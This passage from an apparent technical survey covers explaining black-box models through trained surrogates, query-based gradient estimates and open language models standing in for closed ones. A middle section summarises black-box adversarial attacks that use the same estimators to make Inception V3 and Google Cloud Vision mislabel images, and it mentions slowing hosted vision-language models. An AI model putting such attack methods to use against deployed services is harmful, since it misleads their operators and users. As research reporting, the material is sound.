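| Network | Share of explanation inside the box | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 |
| Surrogate, outputs only | 60.1 | 31.6 |
| Surrogate, outputs and explanations | 71.1 | 24.8 |
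| Second teacher | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| Surrogate, outputs only | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| Surrogate, outputs and explanations | 60.3 | 45.7 |
| Trained without a teacher | 50.0 | 29.0 |

The teachers' overlap scores differ by 28.4 points, but those of their output-only surrogates differ by only 4.1. An analyst who looked at these surrogates would hardly notice that the teachers' explanations differ. For surrogates with the extra term, the difference is 20.9 points. The drop from 28.4 to 4.1 is hard to dismiss, although the scores compare each explanation with a box, so two networks could have the same score and still highlight different pixels.

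In another experiment with correlated features, the training photographs always showed water birds over water and land birds over land, so a network could classify them by background alone. The teacher relied mainly on the bird. Four surrogates of different designs were trained on the teacher's outputs. On test photographs with the backgrounds swapped, they agreed with the teacher on 55.5% to 59.0% of images, where random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Matching the teacher's explanations raised agreement to between 64.4% and 68.7%. The problem is much less visible on photographs with the usual backgrounds.

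On ImageNet, the explanation term helped mostly when training images were scarce. With 50 images per class, it raised agreement between an 18-layer surrogate and a 34-layer teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full training set, it raised agreement from 81.2% to 81.6%. When no relevant images were available and a surrogate learned to imitate an ImageNet classifier only from photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, the two agreed on 16.7% of ImageNet images without the explanation term and 22.1% with it.

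Like the gradient penalty, this method requires access to the teacher's internals, because the explanations come from its gradients or weights. But the explanations can be rough. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed the teacher's explanation just once per photograph, then cropped and flipped it along with the image, and still got most of the benefit with small training sets. This suggests an analyst could try the method on a black box by dividing each image into 49 patches, hiding them one at a time, and training the surrogate to reproduce the 49 changes in output. That would take 50 queries per image instead of 150,529. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues didn't test explanations of this kind, and the black box's responses to images with a patch missing might be erratic.

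### Faithful to the model or to the data

Even a surrogate that follows the original's outputs closely can miss what makes the original worth explaining. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh trained neural networks to predict numbers and then fitted a linear surrogate $g$ to each network $f$. He measured fidelity as the share of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

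$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var} f(x)} .$$

For a network that predicted people's medical insurance costs, this score, an $R^2$, was 0.92. The $R^2$ for predicting the real costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

Some of the drop was unavoidable. No linear surrogate can beat the best linear model on the same records, so a linear surrogate loses any advantage that the network's nonlinear part gives it over that model. This explains the drop to 0.78, but the further drop to 0.67 is puzzling. If both linear models are fitted by least squares to the same records, the surrogate can do worse than the direct model only to the extent that a linear formula predicts the network's errors. The gap of 0.11 would then be most of the 0.13 that the network fails to explain, and a simple linear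 correction would raise the network's score to about 0.98. Training usually captures such an easy improvement, so some of the gap may come from the split between training and test records or from details of the fitting.

The insurance example is also the only one of the three with high fidelity. In the second, the network learned the curve $x\sin x$ between −4 and 4, which is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat and fidelity is about zero. In the third, the network predicted Californian house prices after training only on the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately at the highest incomes, where the network's predictions had become much worse. At high incomes, the surrogate is therefore useful for predicting prices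 but not for explaining why the network goes wrong, since it doesn't make the same errors.

A neural surrogate can fit nonlinear functions, so it need not lose the original classifier's accuracy advantage over simpler models. Jagielski and colleagues found on ImageNet that surrogates trained on the black box's outputs were more accurate than networks trained on the ordinary labels. Stanton and colleagues' single-teacher ImageNet surrogates were slightly more accurate than their teachers. But a fidelity score isn't enough to tell whether a surrogate has kept the advantage. If a black box is right on 95% of images and a surrogate agrees with it on 96%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 91% to 99%, so it could be less accurate than a much simpler model that scores 92%.

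A more demanding check, which requires no true labels, is to measure fidelity only on the images where the black box and the simple model disagree. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 images. A surrogate with an overall fidelity of 96% differs from the black box on 400 images. If all 400 are among the 600, the surrogate matches the black box on only a third of the 600.

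## Gradients estimated from queries without a surrogate

An analyst can estimate the black box's gradient without a surrogate. She changes the input, queries the black box again, and infers the slope from the change in the output. This avoids the error a surrogate would introduce, but each new input she wants to explain needs its own queries.

### One feature at a time

The usual way to measure a slope is the central difference. For feature $i$ it is

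$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is the black box's output, $h$ is the size of the step, and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. To find its error, write $f'$, $f''$ and $f'''$ for the derivatives along feature $i$ and expand both outputs around $x$:

$$f(x\pm he_i)=f(x)\pm hf'+\tfrac{h^2}{2}f''\pm\tfrac{h^3}{6}f'''+\dots$$

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of $f(x-h)$ from that of $f(x+h)$ cancels the $f(x)$ and $f''(x)$ terms, so the central difference $(f(x+h)-f(x-h))/(2h)$ equals $f'(x)$ plus an error of about $h^2f'''(x)/6$. A one-sided difference, $(f(x+h)-f(x))/h$, has an error of about $hf''(x)/2$, which shrinks more slowly as $h$ decreases.

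Suppose the black box in the constructed example returned the probability $\sigma(x_1)$ and ignored $x_2$. At the input (1, 1), its true gradient is (0.197, 0), and the central difference with $h=0.5$ gives (0.195, 0) from four queries. If the black box returns only the hard label, 1 when $x_1$ is positive, its output is a step function, and the size of the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's choice of $h$. At $h=0.5$, all four queries return 1 and the estimate is (0, 0). At $h=1.01$, one of the steps just crosses the boundary and the estimate rises to (0.495, 0). At $h=4$, it falls to (0.125, 0).

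The same caution applies to tree ensembles, whose outputs also change in steps. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) computes finite differences on a boosted tree ensemble with five features. An explanation takes five extra evaluations and 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP.

The number of queries becomes a problem for images. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that estimating one gradient by central differences takes 536,406 queries for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

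### Noise on every feature at once

A cheaper method adds random noise to all the features together. Let $u$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers and let $\sigma$, from here on, be the standard deviation of the noise. The average output over all noisy copies of $x$ is a blurred version of the black box:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big]=\int f(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz,$$

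where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the bell-shaped density of the noise. In the integral, $x$ appears only inside the density. Differentiating with respect to $x$ therefore never touches $f$, and since the gradient of $\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$ is $\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$, the result is

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\big].$$

The analyst adds random noise to the input of each query, multiplies each output by its noise, and averages the products. This estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the black box $f$, rather than of $f$ itself. The formula needs no derivative of $f$, so it works for a forest or a classifier that returns only hard labels as well as for a smooth network.

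For the rule "$x_1>0$", the blurred output is the probability that $x_1+\sigma u_1$ is positive. Its exact gradient at (1, 1) is (0.108, 0) for $\sigma=0.5$, (0.242, 0) for $\sigma=1$ and (0.176, 0) for $\sigma=2$. The gradient changes gradually with $\sigma$, without the jump that the central difference has at $h=1$. Unlike with a trained surrogate, the analyst sets the amount of smoothing, and it is the same for every input.

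Because the noise in the two features is independent, $x_2$ receives zero attribution on average, however closely the features are correlated in the data. But independent noise again makes the queries unrealistic. With $\sigma=1$, the two features typically differ by 1.4 after the noise is added, whereas they normally differ by 0.14.

An estimate from a limited number of queries also contains sampling noise. With 100 queries and $\sigma=1$, the estimate for $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.092 around its true value of zero, which is large next to the 0.242 for $x_1$. Mirrored pairs reduce it. The analyst queries $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$ and averages

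$$\frac{f(x+\sigma u)-f(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u .$$

This is a central difference along a random direction. Fifty such pairs reduce the standard deviation for $x_2$ to 0.040 with the same 100 queries. *ZOO-Prune* (2025) uses the same formula to rank image tokens in vision-language models, where the gradient exists but takes too much computation.

The noise grows with the number of features, because each pair measures the slope in one direction and adds random error in all the others. If the black box is roughly linear over the range of the noise, $m$ pairs in $d$ dimensions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about

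$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d+1}} .$$

With 2,500 pairs, this is 0.87 for a digit image of 784 pixels and 0.10 for the 268,203 values of the colour photograph.

### Image explanations from 5,000 queries

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, combined this estimator with integrated gradients in a method called GEEX. For each query, GEEX picks a random point on the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds noise $\sigma u$ to it. With $n$ queries, the attributions are

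$$\frac{x-x'}{n}\circ\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x'+\alpha_j(x-x')+\sigma u_j\big)\,\frac{u_j}{\sigma},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\circ$ multiplies feature by feature. Spreading the queries along the whole line means that neighbouring points share information, so GEEX doesn't need a separate accurate gradient at each point.

Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per explanation. They tested small networks on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes, and Inception V3, a large network from 2015, on ImageNet photographs. All of these networks ran on their own machines, so they could also compute integrated gradients from the true gradient. They deleted pixels in order of attribution and measured the average relative drop in the network's confidence, where higher is better:

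| Method | Digits | Clothes | Photographs, pixels replaced from a blurred copy | Photographs, pixels replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, true gradient | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient alone | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

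RISE, another black-box method, hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. GEEX scored higher than the other two black-box methods throughout. It scored slightly higher than the true gradient on small images but lower on photographs, as expected, because the noise grows with the number of features. As the number of queries rose, its score on photographs approached that of integrated gradients. To limit the noise on photographs, Cai and Wunder smoothed the perturbations so that neighbouring pixels changed together, which they acknowledge breaks the independence the estimator assumes.

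The test measures how well each method finds pixels that matter to the network. Cai and Wunder compared the attributions with those from the true gradient only by eye.

Cai and Wunder also claim that GEEX, given enough queries, shares the completeness of integrated gradients, but strictly its attributions add up to the difference between two blurred outputs. On the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the two-feature rule's output rises by 1, yet with $\sigma=1$ GEEX would give $x_1$ only 0.683, however many queries it used. With $\sigma=0.3$ the total would be 0.999. Cai and Wunder used $\sigma=1.0$ for the small images and $\sigma=0.3$ for the photographs.

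Two papers address the weaknesses of this approach. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) extends it from images to any type of input and obtains unbiased estimates of Shapley values. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim et al., 2025) deals with unrealistic queries by keeping the estimated gradient on the data manifold, and uses that gradient for both attributions and counterfactuals.

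### Comparing the estimate with the true gradient

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, did measure the match. They call the estimator the likelihood ratio method and prove that its expected value is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which for a smooth network is the same thing as the gradient of the blurred network. On ImageNet photographs, the mean cosine between their estimate and the true gradient was:

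| Noisy copies per image | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.114 | 0.205 |

The cosine rose by a factor of 2.6 between 1,000 and 100,000 copies. If sampling noise were the only problem, it should have risen about tenfold from such low values. Blur is a likely reason for the smaller gain, since the noise added to the copies had a variance of 1 and more queries don't reduce blur.

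They improved the match by adding noise to only one random block of the image at a time. With blocks a tenth of the image's size, the cosine reached 0.385. Their proof that blocks reduce sampling noise assumes that each pixel receives noise in as many copies as it would without blocks, which takes ten times as many queries at this block size. For a fixed total number of queries, their own approximation gives blocks no advantage in sampling noise. Blocks may still help because an image with noise in one block stays much closer to the original than an image with noise everywhere.

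Despite the low cosines, the estimated gradients did better than the true ones in deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 photographs, with 1,000 copies as the standard setting. For an 18-layer network, integrated gradients computed from the true gradients gave an average score of 11.9 as important pixels were deleted (lower is better) and 62.2 as they were inserted (higher is better). With estimated gradients, the scores were 10.3 and 64.8, and with RISE they were 13.3 and 60.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoothing effect of the noise. If they are right, smoothing improves scores on these tests, and a good score is no evidence that an estimate is close to the black box's own gradient. The comparison with RISE may also be uneven, because RISE used 8,000 queries per image, whereas 50 integration steps with 1,000 copies each would take 50,000.

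### A classifier that answers in words

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-Vision, OpenAI's model for answering questions about images. Because it returns text, with no class probability to multiply by the noise, they had to compute a number from each answer. For simple classification, they asked the model to name the object's category and measured how far that category is from a chosen target in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For open-ended questions, they used a second, open model to turn the answer and the correct text into vectors and took the cosine between them.

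The resulting maps distinguish a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but miss many of the sheep in a picture of a flock. In another example, GPT-Vision picked the wrong car when asked about speed, and the map highlighted the car it had picked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't understand speed from the image. The map isn't enough to show this, because a model that understood the question but misjudged the speeds might produce the same map.

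The only evidence here is example images, with no separate query count or numerical test. The gradient is also that of the constructed score, so any error in the second model's measure of how close two answers are becomes part of the explanation, even though nobody trained that model to imitate GPT-Vision.

### The same estimator in attacks

Ilyas and colleagues had already used mirrored pairs to attack Inception V3. They estimated each gradient from 50 queries, adjusted the image using the gradient's signs, and repeated this until the network assigned the image to a wrong class they had picked at random. No pixel could change by more than 0.05.

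| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

By the formula above, 25 pairs in 268,203 dimensions give a gradient estimate with a cosine of about 0.01, which would be useless as an explanation. But the median attack took about 230 such steps, each with fresh noise, so the errors partly cancelled while the progress added up. The whole attack used about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient by central differences. The success rate is also far higher than in Liu and colleagues' targeted surrogate attacks on ImageNet networks, which transferred at most 46% of the time even with an ensemble of four surrogates.

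When a classifier returns only labels, the attacker has to create a graded score by averaging results over noisy copies of the input. Ilyas and colleagues took 50 randomly altered copies of each candidate image and recorded how the target class ranked among the labels returned. They started from a photograph of the target class and moved gradually towards the original image, so the candidates stayed where small changes could affect the labels. Far from a decision boundary, small noise leaves the labels unchanged and the estimated gradient is zero.

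They also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, label a picture of skiers as a dog. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) applies the estimator to hosted vision-language models to make them less efficient.

### A surrogate that only suggests directions

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) combines a surrogate with direct queries. It builds on the earlier Boundary Attack, which needs only hard labels. The Boundary Attack starts with an image of the target class and moves towards the original image while staying just inside the target class. At each step it draws a random sideways direction $\eta$, tries a small move, and keeps the result only if the black box still returns the target class.

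Brunner and colleagues tilt the random direction towards the surrogate's gradient. With both directions scaled to the same length, the new one is

$$(1-w)\,\eta+w\,\eta_{\text{surrogate}},$$

where $\eta_{\text{surrogate}}$ is the part of the surrogate's gradient that points sideways and $w$ sets how far the attacker trusts it. At $w=0$ the search ignores the surrogate, and at $w=1$ it follows the surrogate completely. They found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well. If the surrogate is wrong, the black box rejects more of the moves and the attack slows down, but it doesn't accept a false success.

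The tests used Inception V3 as the target, with a limit of 15,000 queries. The surrogate was a ready-made ImageNet network that had not been trained on the target's outputs. Attacking the surrogate directly and transferring the result to the target succeeded for 9% of images. The Boundary Attack succeeded for 33% alone and 38% with the surrogate. Two other refinements, smoother noise patterns and a mask that concentrates changes where the two images differ, had a much larger effect. Together they raised the success rate to 80% without the surrogate and 85% with it. At 10,000 queries, however, the refined attack did slightly worse with the surrogate (69%) than without it (72%).

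Surrogate gradients helped more when the surrogate was better. In a competition against defended classifiers with 1,000 queries per image, Brunner and colleagues used two networks as surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. The surrogate gradients reduced the median size of the change to the image from 15.1 to 9.5.

An analyst could apply the idea to explanations with a control variate, a standard way to reduce sampling noise. She averages the surrogate's exact gradient over noisy copies of the input, which takes no queries. She then uses queries to estimate the blurred gradient of the difference between the black box and the surrogate, and adds this estimate to the average. The surrogate's errors cancel on average, so a poor surrogate would add noise but not bias. If the difference has a gradient a tenth as large as the black box's, the sampling noise with mirrored pairs also falls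 to about a tenth, which would otherwise take a hundred times as many queries.

### Where the costs cross

If a surrogate takes $Q$ queries to train and a direct estimate takes $q$ queries per input, the two methods have used the same number of queries after $Q/q$ explanations. For digits, *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, reports a surrogate with 95% accuracy from 1,000 label queries, and the surrogates used to attack Amazon and Google did well after 800. For photographs, Jagielski and colleagues used 130,000 or 1.3 million queries. FIMAP's surrogate for the two-feature half-moons data learned from 8,000 labels.

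| Task | Surrogate, once | Direct estimate, per input | Costs cross at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, GEEX | 1,000 | 5,000 | less than 1 explanation |
| Photographs, GEEX | 130,000 | 5,000 | 26 |
| Photographs, GEEX | 1.3 million | 5,000 | 260 |
| Photographs, likelihood ratio | 1.3 million | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Photographs, central differences | 1.3 million | 536,406 | 2.4 |
| Half-moons, central differences | 8,000 | 4 | 2,000 |

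Checking each of the surrogate's explanations on the black box barely changes the number of explanations at which the surrogate and direct estimation use the same number of queries. If a check takes 50 queries, that number rises from 260 to about 263. It rises much more when no suitable images are available. *SoK* cites a surrogate for CIFAR-10 that took 20 million queries to reach about 81% accuracy because the attacker had to generate every input. At 5,000 queries per direct estimate, the two methods would use the same number of queries only at 4,000 explanations.

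Ilyas and colleagues report that one of Clarifai's hosted classifiers costs $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, GEEX would cost $12 per photograph, and the larger surrogate would cost $3,120 before it produced its first explanation. Direct measurement is clearly cheaper for explaining one rejected applicant with ten features, since central differences take 20 queries. But a company that explains every decision would soon save money with a surrogate.

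The crossing points are based only on query counts, although the methods' results differ in quality. An estimate from 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph had a cosine similarity of 0.078 with the true gradient. This is low, but higher than the 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues found between the gradients of independently trained networks.

In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, Pan, Moniz and Chawla train a network to produce explanations, so that later inputs don't each need many queries. DAX, described in KIAC's *Opening the Black Box without Gradients*, trains a student network to imitate the black box only near the input being explained, together with a second network that marks the important regions.

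The analyst can also notice errors more easily in a direct estimate than in a surrogate. If she repeats a direct estimate with fresh noise, the sampling error changes. In the two-feature example, the small value for $x_2$ would be positive about half the time and negative otherwise, so she could tell that it was only sampling error. Repeating the estimate with a smaller $\sigma$ would show how much the smoothing affects the result. A surrogate that splits credit between correlated features because of weight decay would make nearly the same mistake each time she retrained it on similar data, so she could easily assume the result was reliable because it was stable.

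## Open language models used to explain closed ones

Few analysts can afford to train an imitation of a large language model. Many instead study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for closed models such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can only query. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested whether they do. Their experiments examine whether the same parts of the text drive two models' answers when those answers match. The surrogates were existing open models that nobody had trained on the closed models' outputs, so the experiments don't show how good a purpose-built imitation could be.

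### Log-odds and deleted sentences

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities for the most likely tokens. If a prompt $x$ asks for "true" or "false", the analyst can compute the log-odds from two of them:

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x).$$

Positive log-odds mean that the model favours "true". The log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, so any term shared by both cancels out, including the kind that distorted a single logit's gradient in the constructed example.

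To find out how much a sentence matters, the analyst deletes it, queries the model again and subtracts:

$$a_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without segment }i).$$

Suppose a passage reads "In 1998 the city closed the old bridge to cars and gave it to cyclists. Hundreds of people now ride across it every day." The question is whether one can cycle across the bridge. With invented probabilities for a closed and an open model, the calculation is:

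| Text shown | Closed: true, false | Log-odds | Attribution | Open: true, false | Log-odds | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.90, 0.06 | 2.71 | | 0.92, 0.04 | 3.14 | |
| Without first sentence | 0.88, 0.08 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Without second sentence | 0.40, 0.50 | −0.22 | 2.93 | 0.90, 0.06 | 2.71 | 0.43 |

Both models output "true" with similar confidence, but the closed model depends mainly on the second sentence and the open model on the first. An analyst who used the open model to explain the closed one would wrongly conclude that the closed model depends mainly on the first sentence.

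Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement between two models by $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's. They define prediction fidelity as the $r^2$ of the log-odds across all questions, and attribution fidelity as the $r^2$ of the attributions across all deletions. Neither figure is a percentage of matching answers. If one model's log-odds are always twice the other's, prediction fidelity is 1.

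### Eleven models and four benchmarks

The study compared four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It ran five locally and reached the other six through APIs. Three of those six were large Llama models with public weights, so only the GPT and Gemini models, released in 2024 and 2025, were closed in the ordinary sense.

BoolQ, the main benchmark, has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. WinoGrande asks which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and RACE is a four-choice reading test. The medians over all pairs of models were:

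| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Agreement on attention | Attention as a predictor of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences deleted | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words deleted | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 | 0.948 to 0.950 | 0.011 to 0.016 |
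| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

The attention columns cover the open models' attention patterns. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers and need a multi-dimensional version of $r^2$, so their values aren't directly comparable with the others, but the order within each row is. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons (55 pairs of the eleven models in each of seven benchmark settings).

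On BoolQ, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B agreed most closely, with a prediction fidelity of 0.956 and an attribution fidelity of 0.826. Pairs of a locally run model and a hosted one, the relevant case for explaining closed models, had a median prediction fidelity of 0.669 and a median attribution fidelity of 0.404. The smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwen models.

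Attribution fidelity falls from 0.451 to 0.168 when single words are deleted instead of sentences, so an explanation that highlights individual words is much less likely to carry over from one model to another than one that highlights a sentence. The drop is just as large among the locally run models, which return identical outputs every time, so random variation between runs can't explain it. One possible reason is that a sentence in the passage often states the answer directly, while most single words have little effect, which leaves more room for differences between models.

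Chlenski and colleagues also tried rewriting the instructions at the start of the prompt instead of deleting text. On 400 ANLI questions, more detailed instructions raised the average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts in each answer caused by changing the instructions were only very weakly correlated between models, with an average $r^2$ of 0.092.

### Agreement on the answer

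Much of the gap on BoolQ comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false", so the gap is not enough to conclude that the models reach the same answers for different reasons.

Consider two models that get every question right. Let each model's log-odds average 5 on the true questions and −5 on the false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and let the two models' variations within a group be unrelated. If the groups are the same size, the covariance between the models is 25 and each model's variance is 26, so

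$$r^2=\left(\frac{25}{26}\right)^2\approx 0.925 .$$

Within either group, $r^2$ is zero. The high pooled $r^2$ shows only that both models answer correctly, and it doesn't measure whether the same questions are hard for both. Pooling inflates $r^2$ much less for attributions, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so an offset that depends only on the correct answer cancels.

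When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, the gap nearly closed. When they also kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, it reversed:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
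| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The last two rows need some caution because they include only the questions that both models get right. This restriction removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range of values tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues therefore offer this comparison as a diagnostic to read alongside the pooled results. The two rows above don't have this problem, and they show that the models agree about as well on which sentences matter as they do on confidence.

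This changes the meaning of the gap more than the advice for choosing a surrogate. Attribution fidelity stays near 0.43 within each group, so one model's attributions still leave more than half of the variation in the other's unexplained. Matching answers are therefore still weak evidence that two models give them for the same reasons, but they are useful for comparing candidate surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, the rank correlation between pooled prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity was 0.94, so the open model that best matches a closed model's answers will probably also give the best attributions available.

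### Noise floor and ceiling

Chlenski and colleagues estimated what attribution fidelity two models would have if they ignored the content of the sentences, as a baseline for judging the score of 0.451. They shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions still had a median $r^2$ of 0.175 with the other model's.

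This floor arises because the question counts as one of the segments. Deleting the question makes almost any model less likely to give its original answer, so two models that answer alike will appear to agree about the question's importance. Counting only the passage sentences lowers the floor to 0.017 but the observed median only to 0.404. The passage-only figure is therefore the better measure of agreement about evidence.

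A hosted model's attributions can vary when the same experiment is repeated. Across five repeats of the BoolQ experiment, the correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o's attributions and 0.958 for GPT-4.1's. Random noise of this size limits the $r^2$ between these two models to $0.953\times0.958\approx0.913$, the lowest ceiling of any pair. Dividing each pair's $r^2$ by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so nearly all of the disagreement is a real difference between the models.

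### Inside the open model

An analyst could also try to explain a closed model using an open model's internals instead of deletions. The easiest internal signal to read is attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. One model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, even though attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904 on BoolQ.

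Part of the mismatch arises because attributions can be negative and attention cannot. Attention accounts for more of the variation, about 20%, when the attributions are compared by size alone. The figure falls to 14% for passage sentences and to 11% after a correction for sentence length. Attention is therefore a weak guide to how much a sentence matters and indicates almost nothing about which answer it supports. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion", because the signals that require the most access agree best across models but reveal least about what changes the answer.

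A more informative signal is the shift in the model's last internal representation, a long vector of numbers from which it computes the logits. Let $\Delta z$ be the shift that a deletion causes and $v$ the direction that separates "true" from "false". The attribution is then

$$a=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\cos(\Delta z,v).$$

A small shift along $v$ can change the answer, even though a large shift at right angles to $v$ does not. Median agreement among the open models was high for the length of the shift (0.843) but low for the cosine (0.201). The figure for length overstates the agreement, because deleting part of the instructions moves every model's representation a long way. For passage sentences, the agreement on length was 0.599.

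For passage sentences, however, the length of the shift in an open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. An analyst could use it to find sentences that probably matter to a closed model, then delete each one from that model's prompt to see which way it pushes the answer.

### What the interface returns

These measurements depend on log-probabilities, which not every company provides. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users could not get log-probabilities from either at the time of the study. Companies can change what their interfaces return, so an analyst should check the current documentation before planning an experiment.

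Without log-probabilities, she sees only whether a deletion changes the answer. In the bridge example, deleting the second sentence would turn the closed model's "true" into "false", but deleting the first would appear to have no effect. If the interface allows random sampling, she could estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. For a probability of 0.90, a hundred samples would give a standard error of 0.03 but require a hundred times as many queries.

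Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually do so for only a few tokens. The hosted models that Chlenski and colleagues studied returned the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model is nearly certain of "true", the list can omit every spelling of "false". This removed up to 9.4% of a model's label scores on BoolQ and up to 51% on ANLI. For BoolQ, the researchers dropped the affected cases, which excludes the deletions on which a closed model is most confident. When they filled the gaps with an extreme value instead, the median attribution fidelity between local and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They consider the lower figure an artefact, because filling the gaps this way treats every deletion with a missing score as if it had a very large effect.

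A hosted model can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. An analyst may therefore need to retest a surrogate a few months after validating it.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions doesn't tell an analyst whether to trust the surrogate on one of them. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that she could compute from the open model alone. They call it support, and define it as the largest attribution of any passage sentence in favour of the model's own answer:

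$$\max_i\; a_i\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x)\big).$$

High support means that the answer depends heavily on one sentence. In the bridge example, the open model's support is 3.14, which comes from the first sentence.

One study used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and compared which passage sentence most influenced each model. On the third of questions with the highest support, the two models' most influential sentences matched 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support questions, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time.

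Much of the 82% can therefore be achieved without a surrogate. Qwen's attributions do provide more information, because they score every sentence instead of picking one. Within each high-support question, the size of Qwen's attributions explained 61% of the variation in the size of GPT-4o's, while the number of shared words explained 26%.

The pattern held for all six hosted models, with match rates of 76% to 86% on the high-support questions and 43% to 53% on the others. Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller surrogate, gave similar results. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence, and the surrogate's confidence, though a more obvious warning sign, did not predict matches. When Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the surrogate's log-odds, the most confident third had no higher match rate than the rest for any pair of surrogate and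 hosted model.

High support is a good sign that Qwen matches the hosted models mainly when the answer is "true", as it was for over four-fifths of the high-support questions. A passage often states in one sentence that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. When Qwen answered "false", its match with the hosted models was 53% to 68% even on high-support questions.

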